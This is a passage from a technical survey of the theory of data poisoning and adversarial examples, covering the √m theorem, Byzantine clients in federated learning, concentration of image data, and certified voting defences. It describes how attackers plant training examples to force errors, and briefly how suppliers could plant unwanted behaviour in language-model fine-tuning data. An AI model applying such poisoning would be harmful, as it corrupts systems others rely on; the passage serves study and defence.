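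However, an error of ε = 0.05 is too large for most attackers. At μ = 0.1 and q = 10%, it would lower the guarantee from 12.6% to 7.6%, which is less than the 10% probability without an attack. To lose only a tenth of the 2.6-point gain, the attacker needs ε ≈ 0.0026. The cap is then about 3.8 billion trials by the published formula and about 120,000 by the formula for yes/no events.

### Federated learning

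In federated learning, data providers such as phones or hospitals keep their data. A server sends them the current model. Each provider computes an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates into the next model. A dishonest provider can send any update, even one that wasn't computed from real data.

The theorem covers this case because a message need not be a training example. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* lets each provider's distribution depend on that provider and on everything sent so far, so a message can be an update that a client computes from the current model. The earlier requirement that labels be true becomes a requirement that the attack use only updates an honest client could have sent. Filtering out suspicious updates only changes μ, as screening the loan files did.

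To run the attack, a client must be able to simulate the rest of the training, which means drawing plausible updates for every other client. The paper concedes that this may look like too much power, but defends the assumption by comparing it to cryptography, where the standard test of an encryption scheme lets the attacker encrypt any message, even though real attackers rarely can. Attackers may also learn the other clients' distributions gradually from information revealed during training.

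The attacker only needs to know the shared model after each round, because its simulation starts from that model. It doesn't need the honest clients' records or individual updates, so hiding those updates or adding noise to them for privacy doesn't stop the attack. The paper also acknowledges that attacks designed for particular federated systems achieve more than its general bound.

### Arbitrary updates and false data

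Much of the theory since then considers clients that can send arbitrary updates. The literature calls them Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares them with clients that corrupt their own data before training and then follow the training protocol. The attacker of Mahloujifar and colleagues lies between the two. It adapts every message to the history, as a Byzantine client can, but sends only what an honest client might have sent.

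Boudou and colleagues measure the harm by uniform stability, the largest change in the model's loss on any input when one honest example changes. A less stable learner may perform much worse on new data than on its training data. Suppose the loss is convex and k of the m clients are bad. If the bad clients corrupt their data, they worsen the stability by a term of order k/(m − k). If they send arbitrary updates and k is at least m/3, they worsen it by a term of order at least √(k/(m − 2k)). The second term is twice the first when k = m/3, and the ratio grows to more than √m/2 as k approaches m/2.

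The proof uses a server that averages the m − k updates that agree best with one another. Suppose half of the honest clients push a parameter up and the other half push it down. The Byzantine clients push with the first half, but at least twice as hard. The server then keeps the Byzantine clients and the first half, and discards the other half. The Byzantine clients also watch the updates and change their behaviour as soon as a single honest example differs, so one example can reverse the direction of training. Clients with corrupted data cannot do this, because they commit to their data in advance and their updates remain gradients of the same loss function.

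In a simulation of this construction with 15 clients, Boudou and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients from one to seven. In every case, arbitrary updates did more harm than the worst corrupted data. For k below m/3, however, they have not proved that the gap exceeds a constant factor. They suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that each update comes from data they committed to earlier. This would stop arbitrary updates, but the committed data could still be false.

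### How much honest providers differ

No method can guarantee a good model if the attacker controls half or more of the clients. A smaller share can also be too much if the honest clients differ a lot. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that robustness is impossible without some bound on these differences, because the server cannot tell an unusual honest client from an attacker. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that when all honest clients have the same gradients, the server can identify and exclude any client that deviates. The universal attack also fails in that case, because the honest updates have no randomness for it to exploit.

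Most real systems lie between these extremes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) proves guarantees for a design in which all clients learn a common representation but each keeps its own final layer. The final layers then capture most of the differences between clients, and the shared representation improves with more rounds, more local examples and more honest clients. The proof assumes a limit on the error of the server's aggregation rule, and whether this limit is necessary is an open question.

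A server can also benefit from knowing which provider sent which data. Suppose each of 100 branches reports 100 tosses of a fair coin, and ten dishonest branches report only heads. The average over all 10,000 tosses is 55% heads, but the median of the 100 branch averages is only about 50.7%, because honest averages typically lie within five points of 50% and ten extreme branches barely shift the median. If the attacker instead controlled 1,000 tosses scattered evenly over all the branches, the branch averages would center on about 55%, and so would their median.

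Qiao and Valiant introduced this problem in 2018 as learning from untrusted batches, where an attacker corrupts a share η of the batches. Their two algorithms take exponential time. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) adds the requirement that the result reveal almost nothing about any one person's batch.

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) allows more than half of the batches to be unreliable. Several models may then fit the data, and the learner cannot be sure which is right, so it returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which should be close to the truth. Someone with trustworthy information has to choose from the list.

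*Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the idea of known sources to language models. A developer fine-tunes a model on datasets from several suppliers to teach it a skill, and some suppliers may have planted an unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a product. The defence assumes that the developer knows which examples came from which supplier, and that more suppliers' datasets teach the skill than teach any single unwanted behaviour. The second assumption fails if the attacker controls enough suppliers, or if the planted behaviour also appears by accident in honest suppliers' data.

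## How do these results compare with the limits on test-time attacks?

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a limit on defences against test-time attacks in the same paper as the √m theorem, using the same argument in a different space.

In the poisoning proof, each point is a training set whose coordinates are its m examples, and the attacker moves it into the failure region. At test time, each point is a single input whose coordinates are its n features, such as pixels, and the attacker moves it into the error region, the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The adversarial risk for a budget b is the probability that a random input lies within distance b of the error region. When b = 0, this is the ordinary risk.

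### The test-time theorem

Three papers from 2018 had already proved limits on test-time attacks for particular spaces. Gilmer and colleagues did so for points on a sphere, Fawzi and colleagues for Gaussian data, and Diochnos and colleagues for random bit strings. Each relied on an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets of a given size with the smallest neighbourhoods, as Harper's theorem does for bit strings. Mahloujifar and colleagues need only the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs.

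Let ε be the model's error rate and γ the share of inputs on which the attacker may fail. The proof expands the error region twice:

1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) < ε. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of the error region. Otherwise, the inputs farther away than b₁ would make up at least half, and all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of one of them. The error region is larger than α(b₁), so it would have to contain such an input. But then a "far" input would lie within b₁ of the error region after all, which is a contradiction.
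2. Choose b₂ so that α(b₂) ≤ γ. The inputs within b₁ of the error region now make up more than half, so all but a share γ of inputs lie within b₂ of them, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ of the error region.

The theorem covers any space and distance measure for which α(b) falls quickly. Besides the three spaces above, Mahloujifar and colleagues list the solid cube, rotations in n dimensions and random orderings of n items. Isoperimetric inequalities, where available, give smaller budgets.

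When the features are independent and the attacker's budget is the number of features changed, the space is a product space with Hamming distance, as in poisoning. Talagrand's inequality then directly gives the budget √(n · ln(1/(εγ))). The MNIST handwritten digits allow a direct comparison because there are 60,000 training images of 784 pixels (28 × 28) each. The table assumes a failure rate of 1% without an attack and, except in the first row, 99% with one.

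| Changes the attacker needs | Training set of 60,000 images | One image of 784 independent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| On average, for certain success | 372 (0.6%) | 42 (5.4%) |
| At most, by Talagrand's inequality | 743 (1.2%) | 85 (11%) |
| At most, by the two-step argument | 1,128 (1.9%) | 129 (16%) |
| At most, for the polynomial-time algorithm MUCIO | 1,487 (2.5%) | 170 (22%) |

The poisoning attacker has to change more coordinates than the test-time attacker, but a much smaller share of them. With both failure rates fixed, the share is proportional to 1/√n for an image with n pixels and 1/√m for a training set with m examples, and m is usually far larger than n when the images are small.

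### Independent examples and dependent pixels

Real pixels are not independent, so the right-hand column does not apply to real images. In a handwritten digit, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar shades and the corners are nearly always blank. The left-hand column does not depend on how the pixels are distributed, because each image counts as a single coordinate and only the images have to be independent of one another.

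Dependence between features can destroy concentration completely. Suppose each image has 784 pixels, all the same shade, and there are 100 equally common shades. If the model is wrong only about images of one shade, its error rate is 1%, but an attacker who starts with any other image has to change all 784 pixels to cause an error. But some dependent features are still concentrated, such as the positions in a random ordering, so researchers have to measure whether real images are concentrated.

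The answer also depends on how distance is measured. At test time, the attacker often wants the change to go unnoticed, so many studies allow a small change to every pixel instead of using Hamming distance. They measure the change by the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞ distance) or by Euclidean distance (ℓ2).

Inputs with independent features can still be poorly concentrated in ℓ∞ distance. Take inputs with 784 independent Gaussian features and a model that errs whenever the first feature is among its lowest 5% of values. An attacker who can shift every feature by one standard deviation benefits only from shifting the first, which raises the error rate from 5% to 26%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove that no error region of the same probability gives a lower rate, and the figure is the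 same for any number of features. In ℓ2 distance, an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to at least 99% by moving inputs 4.65 standard deviations, whichever inputs the model gets wrong. This distance is small compared with the typical length of such an input, 28 standard deviations, and becomes relatively smaller as the number of features grows.

### How concentrated are real images?

The 2018 theorems suggested that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, might be inevitable. Fawzi and colleagues gave one argument for applying these theorems to photographs. If a smooth function generates images from Gaussian random numbers, a small change in those numbers causes only a small change in the image, so the images keep some of the Gaussian's concentration. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead estimated the concentration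 of image datasets directly.

They looked for the error region that grows least under attack, among all regions containing at least a given share of images. Nobody can search every possible region, so for ℓ∞ distance they considered only regions consisting of everything outside T boxes. Their algorithm groups the most densely packed images into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, which keeps the error region away from most images. They then measured the share of separate test images that fell in the region and in its expansion.

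The smallest expansion within this family provably converges to the true minimum if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together. However, the algorithm may not find that smallest expansion. Any robust region it finds shows that one exists, but it may have missed a better one.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range. The best region grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of test images. In a strongly concentrated space, it would have grown to nearly 100%.

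For a fair comparison with a trained model, they also searched for regions that matched the error rate of a classifier that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 and had trained to resist such attacks. The classifier misclassified 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 53% of attacked ones, while the best matching region grew from 14.2% to only 29.2% of images. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the classifier misclassified 10.7% of attacked images, close to the region's 8.3%, so concentration could explain most of the remaining vulnerability there.

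Prescott and colleagues closed most of that gap with a simpler family of regions. A half-space consists of all images on one side of a flat cut, such as those whose weighted sum of pixel values exceeds a threshold. The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, so its size on a given set of images is easy to compute. Such a region can be robust. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel by 3% of its range can raise the average brightness by at most 3% of the range, which is too little to push most photographs over the threshold. The actual search starts from the directions in which the images vary most.

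They first tested the method on the Gaussian features described above, where the right answer is known. With 30,000 samples, it estimated that a 5% region grows to 26.4%. The true value is 26.0%, and the box method estimated 89.8%. On images, half-spaces gave much smaller expansions than boxes in every case they tested.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Minimum size of error region | Size after attack, boxes | Size after attack, half-spaces |
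|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these benchmarks. The test-time theorem is still correct, but its premise fails for these images and distances, so it doesn't show that their adversarial examples are inevitable. Neither study measured Hamming distance, so we can't infer from them how many pixels an attacker would need to change if each could be repainted freely.

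The studies also do not show that anyone can build such a robust classifier. The classifier in the calculation gives the true label outside the chosen region and a wrong label inside it, so building it directly would require knowing every true label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for working out the real limit. The concentration function does not depend on labels, so the most robust region may consist of images that a trained classifier is not especially likely to misclassify.

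*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) instead estimates the limit from artificial images, using generators that imitate MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Prescott and colleagues object that these images may differ from the real ones.

No measurement of the data can weaken the poisoning theorem in the same way, as long as the training examples are independent.

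### Starting error and more data

The test-time theorem fixes the model and draws the input at random, so it requires the model's error rate to be non-negligible. Anyone with enough labelled test data can estimate that rate. For an attack on one chosen input, the poisoning theorem instead requires that input's chosen-instance error to be non-negligible, and a test set doesn't measure that error.

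The two learners from the first section both have a risk of 1%, but one always errs on the same inputs, while the other's mistakes change with the training set. If the inputs are concentrated, the test-time theorem applies equally to both. The poisoning theorem guarantees an attack on any chosen input against the learner with changing mistakes, but it guarantees nothing for the 99% of inputs that the other learner always gets right.

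More training data affects the two attackers differently. Suppose the training set grows from 60,000 to 6 million images, and both the model's error rate and the learner's failure probability fall from 1% to 0.01%. In the idealised case of independent pixels, the test-time attacker's budget rises from 85 pixels to 104, because the image still has 784 pixels. The poisoning attacker's budget rises from 743 images to about 9,100, but its share of the training set falls from 1.2% to 0.15%.

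A learner may resist poisoning if its failures become exponentially rare as the number of training examples, m, grows. Equivalent protection at test time would require an error rate exponentially small in the number of features, n. For 784 independent pixels, an error rate of e^(−n/10) is about one in 10^34. Standard bounds on error rates usually shrink only as an inverse power of m, so no realistic amount of data would bring them that low. The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, because its error region is empty.

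### Which label counts?

Suppose a loan applicant whom the bank should refuse changes some entries in their own file, and the model approves the new file. Researchers use three definitions of a successful test-time attack:

- Under the error-region definition, the attack succeeds if the altered file still deserves a refusal. If the applicant has really paid off a debt and now deserves the loan, approving it is correct.
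- Under the original-label definition, the attack succeeds because the original file deserved a refusal, even if the new one doesn't.
- Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds whenever the model's answer changes, whether or not either answer was right.

The test-time theorem uses the error-region definition, so it guarantees that the model is wrong about the altered input, but not that the input keeps its original label. An attacker who can repaint 85 of 784 pixels might turn a 3 into an 8 that the model still classifies as a 3. This distinction doesn't matter if the allowed changes never alter the true label, which is plausible for a 3% change in brightness but not for 85 repainted pixels.

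Counting any changed prediction as a successful attack can make even a perfect model look vulnerable. Suppose each of the 784 pixels is black or white with equal probability and the label records which colour is more common. Flipping about 11 pixels is typically enough to change the correct label, and a perfect model must then change its answer too. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that concentration also limits robustness under this prediction-change definition.

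In a poisoning attack on a chosen input, the attacker does not change that input, so its true label stays the same and the model is wrong. The planted examples may look nothing like the ones they replace, but each is labeled correctly.

### Attacks that run in polynomial time

The algorithms that build a poisoned training set one example at a time can also alter an input one feature at a time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove this for inputs with independent features, changes measured by Hamming distance, and a model with a constant error rate. As in poisoning, the attacker estimates a running probability, here by repeatedly filling in the remaining features at random.

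In a test-time attack, each completion takes one query to the model, whereas a poisoning attacker has to train a new model each time. The test-time attacker doesn't need to see inside the model but must be able to generate inputs and find their true labels. Labelling could take the most work if a person has to do it. A poisoning attacker who targets one input needs the true label of only that input, plus a supply of correctly labelled examples.

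At an error rate of 1%, the attack with a fixed threshold would need an average budget of about 12,900 pixels for γ = 1%, which makes it useless because the image has only 784. The later algorithm MUCIO, from *Computational Concentration of Measure*, needs at most 170 pixels.

These algorithms do not carry over to images with dependent pixels. MUCIO can handle dependent data only if later items depend on the attacker's earlier changes, but changing one pixel of an existing image doesn't change the others. A defender might therefore exploit the relations between features.

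### A classifier that computational hardness protects

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct such a defence using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

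The construction starts with any classification problem and a classifier that has a low error rate but is easy to fool by changing a few features. In the new problem, every input x comes with a short signature of x and the public key needed to check it. Each input has a fresh pair of keys, and an error-correcting code spreads the public key over many bits, so that changing a few of them does not change the key that the classifier reads. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the same answer as the old one. Otherwise, it rejects the input as tampered with.

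A polynomial-time attacker has three options, and none of them works:

- Changing the signature but not x leaves the classifier's answer the same or causes a rejection.
- Changing x requires a valid signature for the new version, which the attacker cannot forge.
- Replacing the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows would require changing a constant share of the encoded key's bits, which exceeds the budget.

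The attacker's success rate therefore exceeds the classifier's ordinary error rate by at most a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited time can change x as before and find a valid signature by trying every possible one. Because signatures are short, replacing the signature adds only a polylogarithmic number of changes. The construction assumes that exponentially hard one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

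This doesn't contradict the polynomial-time attacks, because the signature depends on x and the input's features are therefore not independent.

Some systems, such as a self-driving car reading traffic signs, can't reject an input even if it looks suspicious. For such cases, Garg and colleagues design a different problem in which an input carries many copies of a signature. The label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if not, and the classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker must forge a signature to change the answer from 0 to 1, and spoil every copy to change it from 1 to 0.

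The classifier makes no errors without an attack and almost none against polynomial-time attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computing power makes it wrong half the time. The altered inputs mix valid and invalid signatures, which never happens in unaltered data, so this result depends on treating the original input's label as the correct answer.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a classifier resists polynomial-time attackers noticeably better than it resists unlimited ones, and that generating inputs and checking distances are both easy. One can then write a logical formula whose solutions give nearby inputs that fool the classifier. By combining many such formulas, they show how to generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Any defence of this type therefore needs a strong form of the assumption that P ≠ NP, in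 which some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve even on average.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification, where inputs have no signatures. Signing every training example in this way would not stop the polynomial-time poisoning attacks. A signature makes parts of an example depend on each other, but the examples remain independent of one another, and the attacker replaces whole examples, signatures included. In this construction, anyone who can generate ordinary examples can also generate correctly signed ones. If a trusted source signed the data with one secret key, the attacker could no longer create new examples but could still reuse genuine ones if they could collect enough.

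## Which learners and guarantees survive the bounds?

Under the √m theorem, a learner may withstand an attacker who changes a constant share of its data only if its failure probability μ is exponentially small in m. The simplest way to build such a learner is to train many models and take a vote over their predictions.

### A vote among 1,001 models

Suppose the bank holds 10,010 loan files, splits them into 1,001 parts of ten files each and trains one model on each part. The models decide by majority vote whether to approve the applicant, whom a correct model would refuse. Each model wrongly approves the applicant with probability 0.2. The parts have no files in common, so these mistakes are independent.

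The vote fails if at least 501 models approve, and the expected number is about 200. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of failure by e^(−2 · 1,001 · 0.3²), or about e^(−180). The exact probability is nearer e^(−227), which is about 10^(−99).

Replacing a file affects only the model trained on the part of the data that contains it. The attacker has to flip about 300 votes, so they need at least that many replacements, even if one planted file among ten always flips a model.

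The √m theorem is consistent with this count if we treat each part as one coordinate. With 1,001 coordinates and μ = e^(−227), the average budget is √(1,001 · 227 / 2) ≈ 337 parts, and the attacker needs about 301. Applied to the 10,010 individual files, the theorem guarantees an attack that replaces about 1,066 of them. The attacker needs between 3% and 11% of the files, depending on how easily one file changes a small model. If μ were 1%, 152 files would be enough.

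More data now helps the bank. With a million files and the same part size, there are 100,000 voters, and the attacker must flip about 30,000 of them, which still requires poisoning at least 3% of the files.

Voting increases the error on inputs that a single small model usually gets wrong. If each model wrongly approved some other applicant with probability 0.6, the vote would approve that applicant almost every time, even without an attack. Voting pushes the chosen-instance error of each input towards 0% or 100%. With 1,001 voters, only inputs that a single model gets wrong between about 46% and 54% of the time have a chosen-instance error between 1% and 99%.

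The guarantee also depends on the size of the parts. If a model trained on k files errs on the input with probability p_k < 1/2, the attacker must change at least a fraction (1/2 − p_k)/k of the data. For k = 10 and p_k = 0.2, this is 3%. For k = 20, it is at most 2.5%, even if the models never err. Once the small models are right comfortably more often than not, larger parts weaken the guarantee by reducing the number of voters.

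### Certificates

The bank can also measure its protection for each applicant after training. Suppose 801 models refuse and 200 approve. An attacker would have had to flip 301 votes to change the result, so if at most 300 files are false, the honest files would have led to the same refusal. Hanneke and colleagues call such a number a certificate. It guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong.

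*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this into a defence for neural networks. Its attacker may insert and delete examples. If the parts were consecutive blocks, a single insertion or deletion could shift the boundaries and alter every part, so the defence assigns each example to a part by hashing its content. One insertion or deletion then affects only one voter. A replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it can flip two votes, and a margin of 300 protects against 150 replacements.

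Levine and Feizi could certify the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10, or about 0.8% and 0.02% of the training sets. Photographs are harder to learn than digits, so each voter needs more training images, which leaves fewer voters. For attackers who can only change labels, they let every voter see all the images but only the labels from its own part, which makes the voters more accurate.

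The guarantee extends to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and also adds a trigger pattern to the test input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this requires that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Other versions use bagging, which trains the voters on random, overlapping subsets, and their guarantees hold only with high probability.

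### The lethal dose conjecture

Voting tolerates more poison when each model in the vote needs less data. Let n be the smallest number of honest examples from which some learner labels a given input correctly with at least a fixed constant probability. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, NeurIPS 2022) conjectures that, against any learner with N training examples, an attacker who inserts and removes on the order of N/n examples on average can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess. A vote among N/n models, each trained on n examples, tolerates about that many changes, so if the conjecture holds, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

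The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, since poisoning the data doesn't affect them. It also concerns one input at a time. An image of a 1 typically takes fewer examples to learn than an image of an 8, so it should take more poison to corrupt.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for some simple problems. In one, the images already form k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group, which takes on the order of k examples. The attacker picks the label that the learner is least likely to give the target image, which has a probability of at most 1/k, and swaps it with the correct label throughout the training set. This changes the labels of two groups, or 2/k of the data. The learner's answers swap too, so it now gives the correct label with probability at most 1/k.

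In another problem, the s possible inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of s examples to see the target, and the attacker needs to relabel only the copies of the target, which make up 1/s of the data.

The more general argument considers two data distributions that call for different answers. If the statistical distance between them is δ, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes an average share δ of the examples can make one look exactly like the other. But 1/δ is only a lower bound, and learning from noisy labels can take many more examples. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, finding out with 90% reliability that heads is likelier takes about 4,100 tosses (n), so with a million tosses (N), N/n is about 244. An attacker has to replace about 10,000 of the million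 tosses to overturn the majority. As the coin gets closer to fair, the ratio between these two numbers grows without limit. The conjecture therefore underestimates what a defence can tolerate here, unless the constant hidden in "on the order of" may depend on the problem.

The conjecture is still useful in practice because it suggests looking for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained the voters on altered copies of their images, such as shifted or recoloured ones. This doubled the certified robustness of the partition defence on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

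*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to raise the overall error rate. Such an attacker needs a single poisoned set that works against many test inputs, while the conjecture allows a different set for each input.

### Learning from true but biased examples

An untargeted attacker who uses only true labels may be unable to prevent learning. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved this for p-tampering, in which chance decides which examples the attacker controls. They assume the realizable setting, in which some model in the learner's class makes no mistakes. The learner returns any model that fits every training example, and with enough honest data all such models are likely to be accurate.

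The proof first considers an attacker who picks which examples to replace before seeing them. The examples the attacker leaves alone are still independent honest draws. The planted examples have true labels, so a correct model fits the whole training set, and the learner can always find a model that does. Any such model also fits the untouched examples, so it must be about as accurate as a model trained on those alone.

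Under p-tampering, the attacker controls p · m of the m training examples on average, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it controls more than (p + q) · m by e^(−2mq²). If the crooked clerk controls each of the bank's 10,000 files with probability 1%, then taking q = 3% shows that the chance of having fewer than 9,600 honest files is at most about one in 65 million.

Suppose the bank chooses among a million candidate rules. A rule with a risk above 0.5% fits all of n honest files with probability at most 0.995^n, so the probability that at least one such rule fits them all is at most a million times that. With 9,600 honest files, this bound is about 10^(−15). If the clerk controlled half the files, the bank would still have 4,700 honest ones, and the failure probability would be at most about 0.006%. Learning remains possible for any constant p below 1.

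This is consistent with the p-tampering attacks. Their strongest guarantee is an increase from μ to μ^(1−p), which also shrinks exponentially with m if μ does.

### When the attacker reads the examples first

The argument fails if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it, because the remaining examples are no longer a random sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that some problems then become impossible to learn to arbitrary accuracy, even if every label is correct.

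Suppose there are 200 equally common kinds of loan file, and the bank must learn a label for each kind. In one possible world, every kind has the label "repaid". In the other, only kind 200 has the label "defaulted". An attacker who may replace 1% of the files swaps every file of kind 200 for one of kind 199. Among 10,000 files, about 50 are of kind 200, so the attacker's budget of 100 is almost always enough. The bank then sees the same data in both worlds and can only guess the label of kind 200. If the two worlds are equally likely, it guesses wrong half the time, and its average risk is at least 0.25% however much data it collects.

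In general, the proof uses about 2/p kinds, which gives an average risk of at least about p/4. This rules out PAC learning, which requires the risk to become as small as we like, but it might not matter to a bank that could accept a risk of 1%.

### False labels

Kearns and Li's bound for malicious noise uses a similar pair of worlds, but the attacker does not need to read the honest data. Suppose a rare kind makes up a share ε of honest files, and the two worlds differ only in its label. The attacker supplies each file with probability p, the noise rate, and always sends the rare kind with the wrong label. The rare kind then appears with the correct label at frequency (1 − p) · ε and with the wrong label at frequency p. If these are equal, which happens when p = ε/(1 + ε), the learner cannot tell which world it is in. A guarantee of risk below ε therefore requires p < ε/(1 + ε).

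In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz studied the strongest version of the attacker, which reads the whole training set and may also use false labels. If the rare kind makes up a share 2p of the files, this attacker can hide its true label by changing half of the files of that kind. The table shows the risk that each attacker, controlling 1% of the data, can force on a learner with probability one half or more in at least one of the two worlds.

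| Attacker | Labels | Risk that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Positions picked by chance | True | None |
| Positions picked by chance | Any | 1.01% |
| Reads the examples before choosing | True | Just under 1% |
| Reads the examples before choosing | Any | 2% |

For untargeted attacks, then, a small budget can cause only a small error unless the learner is bad. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot spoil, gives a similar result for quantities such as averages. One false entry can move the mean of 10,000 incomes as far as the attacker likes, but it barely moves the median. If honest incomes follow a Gaussian distribution, an attacker must replace about 398 of them to shift the median by a tenth of a standard deviation. The median of honest data would shift that far in a given direction by chance with probability about e^(−35), and for an event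 that unlikely the √m theorem gives an average budget of 417. The share of the data the attacker must replace, about 4%, stays the same as the dataset grows.

This becomes harder when each record has many features. If the attacker controls a share η of the records and we take the median of each of d features separately, the errors add up to a distance of order η√d. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues and Lai and colleagues found polynomial-time methods whose error depends little or not at all on the number of features. One approach is to look for directions in which the data are more spread out than honest data should be, and discard the points that cause the extra spread.

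### The best error against a targeted attacker

A targeted attacker can do more damage with the same budget, because it can use the whole budget against one input. Hanneke and colleagues showed that in the realizable setting, if the attacker knows the test input and may replace a share η of the examples with anything, the smallest error a learner can guarantee is of order d · η, where d is again the VC dimension of the class. For rules that approve everyone above some income, d = 1. For rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a threshold, d = k + 1.

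Their learner is another vote:

1. Split the n examples into about 7ηn parts of at least 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a model on each part with a known method whose average error on s honest examples is at most d/(s + 1). Each voter then errs with probability at most 7ηd.
3. Take the majority.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the voters are wrong about a random test input is at most 6 · 7ηd = 42ηd. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong before the attack. The attacker can affect at most another sixth, so fewer than a third are wrong after the attack and the majority is right. The error under attack is therefore at most 42ηd.

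The matching lower bound uses d kinds of input whose labels are unrelated. One kind is very common, and the other d − 1 each make up a share η/2 of the data. If the target belongs to a rare kind, about ηn/2 training examples are of that kind, and at least half the time no more than ηn are. In that case the attacker can relabel all of them, leaving no information about the target's true label. The rare kinds make up a share (d − 1)η/2 of test inputs, so the error is at least ηd/32. An untargeted attacker would have to divide the same budget among all the rare kinds, so the factor d does not appear in the table above.

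The lower and upper bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. For d = 10 and an attacker who replaces ten of the bank's 10,000 files, the bounds are 0.03% and 42%.

The lethal dose conjecture has the same scaling. In the realizable setting, learning to an error of ε takes on the order of n = d/ε honest examples, and an error of ε under attack corresponds to a poisoned share of order ε/d, or 1/n.

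### Why this doesn't contradict the √m theorem

Suppose a learner trained on 100 million examples has a chosen-instance error of 0.01% on every input, and therefore an ordinary risk of 0.01%. The √m theorem implies that an attacker who replaces about 37,200 of those examples (0.037%) can make it err on any chosen input with 99% probability. For a class with d = 5, the voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues has an error of at most 7.8% against the same attacker.

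The two results are compatible because they restrict how failures can be distributed over inputs. If an input has a chosen-instance error of at least 1%, an attacker with about 30,300 replacements can make the learner get it wrong. The voting learner, tuned to that budget, has an attacked error of at most 6.4%, so such inputs can make up at most about 6.5% of the total. On the remaining inputs, its failure probability must be much lower. A learner can therefore withstand the attack only if its potential mistakes are concentrated in a small part of the input space.

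For example, suppose everyone above some income repays and everyone below it defaults, and the bank approves any applicant who earns more than every defaulter in its files. The bank mistakenly approves an applicant just below the cutoff if none of its m files falls between that applicant's income and the cutoff. If a share s of borrowers lies in that gap, this happens with probability μ = (1 − s)^m. The attacker can cause the same mistake by replacing all of the roughly s · m files in the gap with correctly labeled files from outside it.

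| Share of borrowers in the gap | Failure probability μ, 10,000 files | Files the attacker replaces, on average | Average budget from the √m theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37% | 1 | 71 |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 5 | 158 |
| 1% | about e^(−100) | 100 | 709 |
| 5% | about e^(−513) | 500 | 1,601 |

Only applicants within about 0.05% of the cutoff have a failure probability of 1% or more. An attacker with a budget of ηm files can affect applicants within a share of about η of the cutoff, which is consistent with an optimal error of order d · η for d = 1. However, the learner is fragile against false labels, because one planted defaulter with an enormous income would make it refuse everyone. Voting removes this weakness, because the planted file would affect only one voter.

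### Budgets that shrink as a share of the data

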